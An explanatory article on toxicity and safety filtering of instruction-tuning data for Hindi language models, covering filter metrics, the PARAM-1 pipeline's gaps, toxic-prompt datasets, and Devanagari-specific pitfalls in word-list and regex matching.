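# Safety and toxicity filtering of fine-tuning data in low-resource languages, with Hindi as the main case

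## What is safety filtering of fine-tuning data, and in what sense is Hindi low-resource?

Safety filtering of fine-tuning data means removing abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful examples from the texts that teach a large language model to follow instructions. Developers do this with word lists, trained classifiers or other language models, and most of these tools were first built for English. Hindi is a useful test of how well they work in other languages. It has hundreds of millions of speakers and a fair amount of text online, but it is low-resource for this task because little of that text has been labelled as toxic or harmless.

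### From pretraining to instruction data

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of text and learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave it, having seen the tokens before it. A model at this stage continues text fluently. It does not reliably answer questions, and a question may well get a second question as its continuation.

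Instruction fine-tuning corrects this with a much smaller collection of instruction–response pairs, each of which contains a request, such as "explain in Hindi how crop insurance works", and a good answer. Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025), in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, used 5 trillion tokens in the first phase of pretraining a Hindi–English model and about a million pairs to fine-tune it. The loss has the same form as before, except that they summed it over only the response tokens, so the request serves as context and the model isn't trained to write requests.

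Developers filter fine-tuning data after collecting prompt-response pairs from public datasets, translations, volunteers and other models, and before training on them. They test each pair and drop the ones that fail. They often clean pretraining text in a similar way, but they filter it by whole document. In a fine-tuning pair, either the prompt or the response can be harmful.

Filtering fine-tuning data is different from moderating a deployed model, although the same classifier can do both. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists data filtering and guardrails as separate methods. A guardrail checks the user's message before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. *IndicGuard* (2026), for instance, presents a guard model for Indian languages and reports separate results for the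 safety of user requests and model responses.

When a guardrail wrongly blocks a message, the user sees the refusal and can complain, but if a filter wrongly drops a thousand pairs, the model never trains on them and its users can't know what was removed. A harmful pair that the filter misses can also affect answers to requests that don't resemble it. However, no user is waiting for the filter, so developers can run it slowly, inspect samples of what it removed, and change it before training starts.

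### What counts as toxic

Toxicity covers hate speech, harassment, profanity and identity-based abuse. As Dan and colleagues point out, it also has subtler forms, such as sarcasm and condescension, which are harder to label and detect, and communities disagree about which expressions are toxic. Reclaimed slurs are the usual example of this disagreement. Datasets don't share a single definition of toxicity, so a toxicity figure means little without the definition used to produce it.

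*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) sets an unusually explicit toxicity cutoff for its Hindi pretraining corpus. A language model rated a sample of documents from 1 (suitable for all audiences) to 5 (calls for violence, extreme abuse). Documents at level 3, "moderate toxicity", which includes some insults and offensive language, stay in the main corpus. Those at 4 and above, which contain things like strong hate speech or explicit threats, go into a separate subset of about 499,000 documents out of 83.6 million, or 0.6%. Separating documents at level 3 as well would have removed more text from the main corpus.

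Safety is also broader than toxicity. Instructions for building a bomb are unsafe even when they are politely worded. Pundalik and colleagues set their filter to catch politically and religiously sensitive content as well, which need not be abusive.

Instruction data is also harder to filter because a request can be harmful when the response is not, and vice versa. If someone asks for a joke demeaning a neighbour's caste and the response declines and explains why, the request is toxic but the pair is still good training data, since it shows the model how to refuse. A filter should, however, remove a pair in which someone asks for a harmless joke about neighbours and the response uses a caste slur.

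Developers create pairs of the first kind on purpose. *IndicLLMSuite* (Khan, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) released about 123,000 toxic prompts with non-toxic responses. Roughly 32,000 of the prompts came from an existing English dataset, where the model Llama 2 had classified them as toxic, and each was paired with a refusal that gives the reason. For the other 90,000 or so, a model with little safety training wrote toxic prompts as instructed, and Llama 2 answered them. The team then machine-translated everything into 14 Indian languages. A filter that treats each pair as one block of text and looks for offensive words would remove much of this collection, including its examples of refusals. Keeping the pairs carries less risk if the loss covers only the response, because the model is then not trained to produce the toxic prompt.

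### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter either removes an item or keeps it, and the item either is harmful or is not, which gives four outcomes. Take an invented set of 10,000 pairs, of which 200 are harmful, and a filter that removes 300:

| | Filter removes it | Filter keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pair | 150 (true positives, TP) | 50 (false negatives, FN) |
| Harmless pair | 150 (false positives, FP) | 9,650 (true negatives, TN) |

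Precision is the share of removed items that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the filter removes:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{150}{300} = 0.50 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{150}{200} = 0.75$$

F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either of them is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly removes:

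$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.60 \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{150}{9{,}800} \approx 0.015$$

So this filter wrongly removes only 1.5% of the harmless pairs, yet half of the pairs it removes are harmless. A developer can make the filter look excellent or poor by quoting only one of these figures. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 98% here, but a filter that removed nothing would also score 98%.

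Precision depends heavily on how much of the data is harmful. If the same filter, with the same recall and false positive rate, runs on a cleaner set with only 20 harmful pairs in 10,000, it removes 15 harmful pairs and about 153 harmless ones, and precision drops to 9%. Instruction data that has already been curated may be closer to this second case, so precision measured on a test set with many abusive examples will overstate the filter's precision on such data.

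Most classifiers output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an item is removed. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also produces more false positives, so the right setting depends on which kind of mistake does more damage.

The Hindi toxicity classifier that Fatimah and colleagues trained reached 89.57% accuracy when they reduced its five levels to two, acceptable and toxic. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.74. With toxic texts as the minority, these two figures imply an F1 of about 0.94 on acceptable texts and only about 0.54 on toxic ones. The test labels came from the language model that had rated the documents, so the scores measure agreement with that model and not with Hindi speakers.

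### Is Hindi really low-resource?

About 611 million people speak Hindi, 347 million of them as a first language. Only English and Mandarin Chinese have more speakers. Fatimah and colleagues cite this ranking but still class Hindi as low-resource, mainly because it has little public digital data and has received little research investment.

Counts of the web partly support them. According to W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by web panels* (2026), fewer than 0.1% of websites with a known language use Hindi, while a later W3Techs count (2026) puts English at 49.7%. The internet-language observatory OBDILCI estimates that Hindi accounts for 3.77% of all webpages and English for 20.08%, though Hindi's share falls to 0.75% on the most visited sites. The two estimates for Hindi probably differ partly because W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts webpages, and neither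 is likely to be accurate to the decimal. Both are well below the roughly 7.5% of the world's population that speaks Hindi.

*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found no agreed definition. Some used it to mean too little data, others to mean too few speakers, experts or software tools, or a lack of money and political standing. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%, compared with 6.9% for a lack of online data and 1.7% for a lack of digitised text.

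Hindi therefore appears in every category, depending on the paper. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages, and puts Hindi in the middle band (0.1% to 1%) with Swedish and Korean. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025), on machine translation, uses another web corpus and also rates Hindi "Mid". Researchers who work on Indian languages tend to rank it higher. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian datasets, gives Hindi and Tamil as examples of high-resource languages, though Tamil is in the lowest band by Common Crawl share. *BhashaSetu* (2026) groups Hindi with English as high-resource and reserves "truly low-resource" for languages like Mizo. For one grammar task, it had 12,000 labelled sentences each for Hindi and English, and 502 for Mizo.

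An older scheme separates labelled from unlabelled data, which these labels do not distinguish. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by counting labelled datasets in two catalogues and using Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. Class 3 is for languages with a strong web presence but too little labelled data. *IndicTrans2* (2023) cites this scheme when it places Hindi in class 5, the richest, and Bodo, a language with 1.4 million native speakers, in class 1. But it also places Bengali in class 5, while the 2020 paper plotted it in class 3, so the Hindi ranking is best attributed to *IndicTrans2* alone.

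Indian languages differ widely in how much text is available, measured in tokens. Khan and colleagues built a pretraining corpus for 22 of them from sources that people had checked, machine translations from English, and text filtered from existing web collections.

| Language | Checked sources (millions of tokens) | All three parts (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 12,617 | 34,544 |
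| Bengali | 10,604 | 30,028 |
| Tamil | 3,985 | 17,360 |
| Bodo | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Santali | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first column gives the fairest comparison, since Bodo and Santali have no text in the other two. Even in that column, Hindi has over 8,000 times as much text as Bodo and about 42,000 times as much as Santali. Calling all three "low-resource" hides differences that matter to a developer. The corpus contains less English (12,760 million tokens) than Hindi only because the team was collecting text for Indian languages; Pundalik and colleagues had 3.48 trillion English tokens available.

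"Low-resource" is a poor description of Hindi in 2026 when it comes to raw text, but it fits the narrower job of detecting harmful content much better. Pundalik and colleagues wrote of "low-resource safety detection", which can be read as describing the task rather than the language. Toxicity classifiers learn from labelled examples, which English has had for much longer. Dan and colleagues list one English collection, from the Jigsaw competitions, with about 160,000 training comments. Its multilingual successor added six languages for testing, none of them Indian, but its training labels still came from English. Fatimah and colleagues had 90 billion tokens of Hindi but still had to create their own toxicity labels by machine.

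### Devanagari, romanised Hindi and code-switching

Standard Hindi uses the Devanagari script, which runs from left to right. Each consonant letter carries a built-in vowel, and other signs change or cancel it. Marathi, Nepali and Bodo use the same script, so a program cannot identify Hindi from the script alone.

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, especially in informal messages. This romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, so the word नहीं ("no" or "not") may appear as *nahin*, *nahi* or *nhi*. A program that compares strings of characters treats these as three unrelated words.

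Code-switching is the use of two languages in one text or sentence, and the Hindi–English mixture is called Hinglish. In *mera phone hang ho gaya, please help karo* ("my phone has frozen, please help"), the grammar is Hindi and four of the words are English. Fatimah and colleagues trace the habit to colonial history and to the place of English in Indian schools, media and online life. Hinglish can be written in Devanagari, Latin script or both at once. It also appears in instruction data. Khan and colleagues asked the people they recruited to write some prompts in Indian languages and others in English, in romanised form or in a mixture.

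## How does a real project filter its Hindi instruction data?

The paper on PARAM-1, the BharatGen team's 2.9-billion-parameter Hindi–English model, describes each stage of preparing its instruction data and includes a prompt the team used for filtering. In several places, the description doesn't match the prompt or the published figures.

### Where the pairs came from

Pundalik and colleagues began with public instruction datasets. Most were in English, such as OpenOrca, UltraChat and Dolly. Fewer were available in Hindi, among them IndicAlign, which Khan and colleagues released. Pundalik's team also digitised bilingual books and study material for India's civil service examinations and rewrote the contents as questions and answers.

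The team created another part by giving Indian texts to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, and having it write instruction–response pairs from them. The texts included DharmaWiki entries on Hindu philosophy and history, literary works and speeches, transcripts of mixed Hindi and English speech, and documents on law, farming, finance and government. Finally, the team took about 207,000 pairs they considered culturally neutral from Tülu 3, a large English instruction collection.

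Much of this material is about religion or politics, yet the team also set out to remove content that was "politically or religiously sensitive in the Indian context". A question about caste quotas in government jobs could easily count, though a civil service candidate needs to be able to answer it. Because the team doesn't define "sensitive", nobody outside it can tell whether the filter should have kept such a question or whether it did.

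### The two filtering stages

The team first removed examples that contained code or mathematics, using both rules and models, because they wanted a model for general questions and conversation. In the same stage they removed offensive, casteist and sensitive content with "rule-based heuristics and model-assisted classifiers". They gave Hindi examples special attention because of "higher lexical ambiguity", which presumably means that more Hindi words have both harmless and offensive uses. They offer no evidence that Hindi is more ambiguous than English, and they don't explain what the special attention was. It could have been a different threshold, a second classifier or people reading the flagged examples, and each would affect the error rate differently.

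Next, Qwen-32B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, scored the remaining pairs on relevance, fluency, helpfulness and how closely the response matched the request. The team kept a pair only if it scored 5 out of 5 on all four.

Quality scoring could remove safety data by accident. In the earlier example, the user asks for a casteist joke and the response declines. The relevance criterion requires the request to be "appropriate", and the helpfulness criterion requires the response to address the query directly and in enough detail. The judge could mark the pair down on both, and one lost point is enough to drop it. The team doesn't report how many refusals survived.

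There is also some reason to doubt the scores themselves. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M*, a post about a 24-billion-parameter model for Indian languages, describes a test of how often a judge gives the better of two responses the higher score. Llama 3.3 70B, which had to write down a score from 0 to 9, got this right 56% of the time on average across the languages tested. Guessing would give about 50%. Ties between whole-number scores may explain part of this. Sarvam AI then used the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each digit $i$ to compute a finer score:

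$$s = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \, p_i$$

For example, if the model puts a probability of 0.6 on 7 and 0.4 on 8, the score is 7.4. This raised accuracy to 73%, and fine-tuning the judge on rated responses raised it to 86%. Qwen-32B-IT may be a better judge than Llama 3.3, and the test covered quality, not toxicity. Still, Pundalik and colleagues kept or dropped every pair based on such scores, and they report no test of how well the judge worked in Hindi.

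The Tülu 3 pairs went through the same steps, plus a rule that removed text in languages other than Hindi and English. For the pairs generated with DeepSeek-V3, which have the most Indian content, the team mentions only quality scoring, though they may also have run the safety filter.

The result was a dataset of about 1 million pairs and a "hard-filtered" subset of about 473,000, which supposedly met the strictest thresholds for alignment, safety and fluency. But if every pair in the larger set had already scored 5 out of 5 for fluency and alignment, the team couldn't have set a stricter threshold on those scales. Either the larger set contains pairs with lower scores, or the team used another test to remove the other 527,000 or so. If that test was a lower toxicity threshold, it removed about half the pairs, and a reader would want to know how many of those were really toxic.

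The dataset used to train the released model is also uncertain. BharatGen's entry in the Indian government's model catalogue for an early fine-tuned version, *Param-1-Instruct*, lists 0.8 million training samples, which matches the size of neither set.

Pundalik and colleagues promise that Section 8 of their paper will include a comparison of models trained on the two sets, but it doesn't. If the smaller set had produced a model that was just as capable and less toxic, that would have been evidence for strict filtering.

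### The filtering prompt

The paper's appendix on data filtering contains a single prompt, written in English. The team doesn't name the model they ran it on. For each pair, they ask the model to rate the answer's quality and how much code, mathematics and toxicity it contains, and to list the languages used. They ask for only the ratings, with no explanation.

The instructions and the output template use different toxicity scales. The instructions set a range of 0 to 5, where 0 means none, 1 means minimal and 5 means highly toxic or offensive, but they don't define scores from 2 to 4. The template allows only 1 to 5, so a judge that follows it would have to give a harmless answer about crop insurance a 1, the score for minimal toxicity, instead of a 0. The same model might switch between the two scales from one pair to the next.

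The effect of confusing scores of 0 and 1 depends on the removal threshold, which the team doesn't publish. If they removed everything above 0, they would have lost every harmless answer that got a 1. If they removed only scores above 1, they would have kept answers with minimal toxicity, which may be what they wanted. At a threshold of 3 or more, the confusion would make no difference.

The model rates toxicity in the answer only. This suits training where the loss covers only the response, and it keeps good refusals of toxic requests from being filtered out, but it can miss answers that are harmful only in context. For example, "Yes, that's true" is inoffensive by itself but harmful in reply to a question about whether people of a certain caste are dirty. The model is also given the question, so it might catch this, but the prompt doesn't instruct it to interpret the answer in light of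 the question.

The prompt doesn't mention caste, religion or politics. A polite answer that advises people to marry within their caste, or one that praises one political party, could well get a 0 for toxicity. If the team removed such content, they probably used the rules and classifiers to do it, but they don't publish the word lists or name the classifiers.

The prompt alone can't have produced the quality scores either. It includes only one quality rating, but Qwen-32B-IT reportedly gave four. The team must have used at least one other prompt or changed the pipeline at some point.

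The main text also refers readers to the appendix for the "heuristic filters" and scoring templates, but the filtering appendix contains no heuristics. The paper doesn't report the number of items removed in Hindi or in English, or any estimate of precision or recall. Readers would have to guess most of the safety filter to reproduce it, and they can't tell from the paper whether it worked better in English than in Hindi.

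### Testing the result in English

Pundalik and colleagues base their safety claims for PARAM-1 on ToxiGen, a dataset of over 270,000 machine-generated English statements, toxic and benign, about 13 minority groups. They prompted each model with text from ToxiGen, including adversarial examples meant to draw out toxic replies, and used an automatic classifier to judge the replies. They conclude that PARAM-1 has "lower or comparable toxicity rates" relative to Sarvam-1 (another Indian model) and other multilingual models. They credit this to their data curation and instruction tuning, which they say target safe responses in English and Hindi.

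The paper has no toxicity results for Hindi, although the team gave Hindi special attention during filtering. Its only toxicity chart is captioned "Toxicity scores English".

Even for English, the test is weak evidence about the filter's effect. The team says it used PARAM-1's pretraining checkpoint, the model before instruction fine-tuning, in its comparisons with other models. If the toxicity test also used that checkpoint, the filtered instruction data can't have affected the result. If the test used the fine-tuned model, the team would still have needed to compare that model with a second one, fine-tuned on the same data without the safety filter. Without that comparison, a low toxicity rate could just as well come from the pretraining data, which the team describes filtering for quality, duplicates and personal information, but not for toxicity.

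The phrase "lower or comparable" also needs supporting numbers, because the paper's text and figures disagree elsewhere. The team describes PARAM-1's score of 3.259 for English writing as "slightly ahead" of Sarvam-1's 3.318, although higher scores are better. They also report 48.3% on a Hindi exam benchmark in the text but 30.17% in the table.

### Keeping the toxic prompts

IndicAlign-Toxic, the collection mentioned earlier, includes toxic prompts that a filter would remove and pairs them with safe responses. It is part of IndicAlign, one of PARAM-1's sources. Khan and colleagues define a toxic prompt as one that can, but need not, lead to a toxic response. For example, they show a hostile answer and a reasonable one to a question about whether false accusations of sexual harassment are a bigger problem than harassment itself.

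About 32,000 of the prompts came from HH-RLHF, a set of English conversations that the AI company Anthropic had released for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. After seeing a few worked examples, Llama 2 70B labelled 19% of the dataset's 169,000 opening prompts as toxic.

For the other prompts, the team used a grid with three dimensions: the type of content (such as vaccine misinformation or ethnic insults), the target group (such as Gujaratis or South Indians) and the style of the prompt (such as direct, misleading or role-play). They drew 100,000 random combinations and had Mistral 7B write five prompts for each. They then sampled about 90,000 of the roughly 490,000 resulting prompts, nearly one per combination. Finally, they translated the whole collection and converted the translations to Latin script as well.

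Llama 2 labelled the prompts in English, before translation, so ambiguous Hindi words couldn't cause labelling errors. But an English prompt translated into Hindi is a poor substitute for the abuse that Hindi speakers actually write, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their translations may miss Indian nuances. The grid's prompts do cover Indian target groups, but a model wrote those in English too.

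When Llama 2 wrongly flagged a harmless question, the team paired the question with a refusal rather than removing it as an ordinary filter would. The dataset therefore teaches models to refuse that question in 14 Indian languages. The team doesn't report how often this happened. They also assume that Llama 2's safety training was good enough to make its answers safe, and they warn that the method can produce nonsensical prompts that make a model worse.

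It is unclear whether PARAM-1 was trained on any of this collection. Pundalik and colleagues list IndicAlign as a source but don't say whether they used its toxic part. If they did, the quality stage might have dropped refusals that the safety filter kept.

### What other developers disclose

Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024) report in *AIRAVATA* how many examples they filtered out when building one of the earlier Hindi instruction-tuned models. Their filter tested translation quality, and they describe no toxicity filter. They translated English examples into Hindi, translated the Hindi back, and kept an example only if the result was close enough to the original. This removed 18,777 of 171,234 Hindi examples, or 11%. It removed 25% of the examples from a collection of real user chats and under 1% of those from Dolly, which has prompts written by company employees. Publishing similar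 counts for a toxicity filter wouldn't be difficult and would show whether it removes more Hindi than English.

Sarvam AI used Llama 3.3 70B to check Sarvam-M's fine-tuning data for bias about political entities, ideologies, regions, cultural groups, nationalities and races, and flagged about 0.5% of prompt–response pairs. The company then had models write new responses for those pairs, so a false positive meant an unnecessary rewrite but didn't remove the prompt. In one published example, the question is about redrawing electoral districts in the United States, and the original response recites the Chinese government's policy of non-interference. The list of categories doesn't include caste or religion by name, though "cultural groups" might cover some of both.

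Sarvam AI's 2026 post *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes a more deliberate approach to safety for the company's larger models. Sarvam built a fine-tuning set around standard and India-specific risks, added prompts that had caused trouble in automated attacks, and paired them all with safe responses. The responses in its general fine-tuning data went through "rigorous quality filtering". The post gives no sizes, removal counts or error rates for the safety data, so its description is less specific than the one for Sarvam-M.

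Singh, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give more detail in *Nanda Family* about two Hindi–English models developed mainly in the United Arab Emirates. They removed "sensitive or harmful words and sentences" from the pretraining text by keyword, but publish neither the keywords nor the amount removed. They also found that milder general cleaning rules preserved valuable Hindi text without lowering the overall quality, so strict settings copied from English may discard useful text.

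They describe their safety data much more fully. Five experts wrote about 1,200 risky prompts, and 20 annotators used language models to produce another 50,000. The team then applied eight known methods of attacking a model's safeguards to create 100,000 more. Annotators also wrote 50,000 harmless questions that look like dangerous ones, to stop the model from refusing too much. These add up to the 200,000 examples mentioned in the main text, but the table of training data lists only 20,000, apparently because they trained on a sample.

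Singh and colleagues also tested the safety of several Hindi-capable models. They used 1,055 risky questions in English, the same questions translated into Hindi, and 212 prompts that native speakers wrote in Hindi. GPT-4o judged the responses, and the table gives the percentage it considered safe.

| Model | English questions | Translated into Hindi | Written in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda-87B | 96 | 95 | 93 |
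| Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B | 89 | 87 | 92 |
| Sarvam-M | 90 | 82 | 85 |
| Krutrim-2 | 89 | 77 | 75 |
| Airavata | 63 | 62 | 27 |

Every model in the table scores lower on the Hindi translations than on the English originals, some only slightly. Airavata's score falls from 62% to 27% on the prompts written in Hindi, so a translated test can miss a serious weakness. But the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others, because GPT-4o graded those responses on a different scale. All the prompts are risky or sensitive, so a model that refused everything could score very well. The top-scoring model comes from the team that designed the test, and that team didn't test PARAM-1.

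These percentages measure how models behave after all their training, so they don't show whether a filter removed the right examples. None of these teams gives an error rate for a Hindi toxicity filter when describing how it built its fine-tuning data. BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking*, a 2026 successor to PARAM-1, covers English, Hindi and 21 other Indian languages. Its entry in the government's catalogue contains nothing about safety filtering.

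Some newer Indian datasets depend less on filtering collected text. For *Pragyaan* (2025), annotators refined machine-written examples in ten languages to produce 22,500 instruction pairs and a separate set of 100,000 examples for teaching preferences, including safety. At that scale, people can correct bad examples by hand, which is impractical for trillions of tokens. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes about 2.5 trillion tokens of pretraining text in twelve Indian languages, which NVIDIA produced by machine-translating selected English documents. A developer can filter the English originals of translated text, where the tools work best, but still has to check what the translation added or changed.

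The published accuracy figures for Hindi are for safety classifiers that developers release as separate tools. *IndicGuard* reports an F1 of 0.84 for Hindi requests and 0.81 for Hindi responses. Fatimah and colleagues released their toxicity classifier with the labelled data behind it, so other teams can measure its mistakes.

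## How do word lists and other rules decide what to remove?

The PARAM-1 paper doesn't include the rules its developers used to remove offensive Hindi text. Most word-list filters work in much the same way, though, and a typical one has five steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that characters that look the same also have the same encoding.
2. Split the text into words.
3. Check each word against a list of offensive words.
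4. Divide the number of matches by the total number of words.
5. Remove the text if the result is above a threshold.

For a text with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, a list $L$ and a threshold $\tau$, the filter removes the text if

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[w_i \in L] > \tau$$

where $\mathbf{1}[w_i \in L]$ is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't. Some developers skip the last two steps and remove any text with a single match.

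Dividing the number of listed words by the text's length stops a long text from failing because of one or two words, but the right threshold depends on how long the texts are. Listed words make up 0.3% of a 1,000-word news report that quotes a slur three times, and 8.3% of a 12-word answer that quotes it once. With a threshold of 1%, the filter keeps the report and removes the answer, so a threshold that works for web pages may be far too strict for instruction data.

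### Whole words and parts of words

The simplest way to check a text against a word list is to search for each listed string, even inside longer words. This method, called substring matching, also flags harmless words that happen to contain an offensive string. Programmers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

A Hindi example is गांडीव (*Gandiva*), the bow of Arjuna, a hero of the epic *Mahabharata*. Unicode, which assigns a number (a code point) to each character, represents the word as six code points: ग, a vowel sign, a nasal dot, ड, another vowel sign and व. The first four spell गांड, a vulgar word for the buttocks, so a substring filter that lists this word would flag any passage that names Arjuna's bow. PARAM-1's developers generated some of their instruction data from articles on Hindu philosophy and history, which could easily mention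 the bow.

Whole-word matching avoids this error. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), a Meta project on machine translation for about 200 languages, counted a listed word only if it had a space or the start or end of the line on each side. The filter therefore doesn't find "ass" in "bass", and wouldn't find गांड in गांडीव. Taken literally, the rule would miss a listed word with a comma or a Hindi full stop (।) attached, unless the program removed punctuation first.

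Many programmers would instead use a regular expression, a pattern for searching text. In Python, `\b` marks the edge of a word, so `\bass\b` matches "ass" but not "bass". This is unreliable in Hindi. Python's current documentation defines a word as a run of alphanumeric characters and underscores, and Python counts Devanagari letters, but not vowel signs, as alphanumeric. nlmiles (2007) reported on Python's bug tracker that this splits Devanagari words into small pieces. RegEx4All (2009) gave an example from Gujarati, which has similar vowel signs, where a whole-word search for રત also matches રતા.

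Python's regular expressions don't count Hindi vowel signs as word characters. In गांडीव, a vowel sign follows ड, so Python treats ड as the end of a word and `\bगांड\b` matches. The same rule also makes filters miss words. गधा ("donkey" or, as an insult, "fool") ends in a vowel sign, so Python finds no word edge between it and the following space, and `\bगधा\b` fails to match even when the word stands alone.

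| Matching method | Finds गांड on its own | Finds गांड in गांडीव | Finds गधा on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| Spaces on both sides | Yes | No | Yes |
| Python's standard `\b` | Yes | Yes (wrong) | No (wrong) |

Splitting the text with Python's standard pattern for words, `\w+`, is even worse. It turns गांड into two separate letters, so the filter can't match it to the list, and the extra pieces inflate the word count. A developer who had tested the filter only on English text wouldn't notice the problem. Another Python package, `regex`, handles these words properly. In a test that a contributor posted in the same bug discussion, it matched हिन्दी ("Hindi") as one word of six code points, while the standard module stopped after the first.

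### Encodings, spellings and word endings

Even with correct word boundaries, a filter can miss a listed word because some Devanagari letters have two encodings. For example, ड़ can be a single code point or the letter ड followed by a separate dot. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares code points treats them as different.

Unicode normalisation solves this particular problem. *Don't Touch My Diacritics* (2024) explains that two sequences are canonically equivalent if they have the same meaning and appearance. The most common form, NFC, breaks characters into their parts and then recombines them by fixed rules, so equivalent sequences come out the same. ड़ always becomes the letter plus the dot. The developer has to normalise both the list and the text, or they may still not match.

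NFC doesn't remove the zero-width joiner and non-joiner, two invisible characters that some models insert inside Devanagari words for no reason. A slur with one of these in the middle may look normal to a reader and still get past the filter. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) describes a second step that deletes both characters. NFC also doesn't unify sequences that look alike but aren't canonically equivalent, such as the vowel आ and the letter अ followed by a vowel sign. *XTREME-UP* (2023), a benchmark for languages with little data, applies "visual normalization" after NFC to handle many ambiguous cases that NFC doesn't cover.

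Both kinds of normalisation leave the text looking the same, so neither can merge different spellings of the same word. हिंदी and हिन्दी are both correct spellings of "Hindi", and गांड also has the variant गाण्ड. The list needs both forms, or the filter needs a rule that converts one into the other. Romanised Hindi has many more variants.

Hindi words also change their endings. गधा becomes गधे in the plural and गधों before words like "to" or "from", so a list with only the dictionary form misses the other two. Substring matching doesn't help, because each form ends in a different vowel sign. The developer could shorten the entry to the shared stem, गध, but a substring search for that also matches मगध (*Magadha*), an ancient kingdom in eastern India. Matching the stem only at the start of a word would avoid flagging Magadha, but the same rule applied to गांड would still flag Gandiva. Listing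 every form separately is safer but takes more work.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested the safety of Hindi-capable models with Hindi prompts designed to draw out toxic text. They checked the output using GPT-4 as a judge and exact matching against the Hindi word list from *No Language Left Behind*. The list missed several toxic outputs because it was short and contained mostly stems, so other forms of the same words did not match. The comparison depends on GPT-4's judgement because the team chose not to expose human raters to the material.

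### Setu's filter for Indian languages

Setu, the pipeline Khan and colleagues built to clean pretraining text in Indian languages, uses lists of "NSFW" (not safe for work) words. People helped create the lists, following the approach of an earlier Indian corpus, IndicCorp V2. Setu removes a document if listed words make up too large a share of its words. The team set a separate threshold for each language, but their description of the filter, in the paper's appendix, doesn't give the values.

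Separate thresholds for each language make sense because the lists differ in length and the languages differ in how they build words. A language that combines several meanings in one long word has fewer words per document, so a single match makes up a larger share of them. But with separate thresholds, a filter can keep a document and remove its translation, even if both are equally offensive.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not fully capture or mitigate toxicity and sometimes results in false positives". They don't estimate how often either error happens. They report how much text each stage of Setu removed, but the word filter shares a stage with filters for short lines and repeated phrases, so these totals don't show how much it removed on its own.

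Some of the text was also fairly clean before Setu processed it, because volunteers had checked the websites for the verified part of the corpus and rejected adult, gambling and generally toxic ones. This screening probably lowered the word filter's precision.

The documentation for *Setu*, a pipeline from the research group AI4Bharat, describes an option to save the documents that its word filter removes. A Hindi speaker could read a few hundred of them and estimate the filter's precision in an afternoon. Measuring recall would take longer, because harmful documents may be rare among those the filter keeps.

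Rules unrelated to offensive words can also remove good text. Setu removes documents with a high share of characters outside the Latin and Indian scripts, mainly to catch pages in the wrong language. Khan and colleagues show that this rule also flagged a Hindi page of mental arithmetic tricks because of its mathematical symbols.

### The lists from *No Language Left Behind*

Costa-jussà and colleagues made their lists to find translations that contain an offensive word the original doesn't. They wrote an English list of profanities, slurs, bullying expressions and sexual terms, and had professionals translate it into about 200 languages. Each entry came with information such as its part of speech, its level of formality and a link to a dictionary definition of the offensive sense. The translators could add inflected forms and replace an ambiguous word with a short phrase that was more clearly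 offensive.

The translators could also suggest about forty items that had no direct English equivalent. A Hindi caste slur could probably have entered the list only this way. The finished lists ranged from 36 to 6,078 entries, with a median of 143. The longest lists tended to be for languages with many word endings, such as Czech, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many different insults a list covers.

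To test the lists, the team took English comments that people had labelled for the Jigsaw competition, 13.8% of them toxic, and machine-translated them into the other languages. They compared a rule that flagged a comment for containing one listed item with a rule that required two different items. The averages below cover only languages for which the translation system reached a minimum quality score.

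| Language | Items required | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 62.8 | 71.4 | 66.8 |
| English | 2 | 88.1 | 19.7 | 32.3 |
| French | 1 | 59.6 | 63.6 | 61.6 |
| French | 2 | 79.2 | 14.2 | 24.1 |
| Average of translated languages | 1 | 56.0 | 22.8 | 29.0 |
| Average of translated languages | 2 | 76.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

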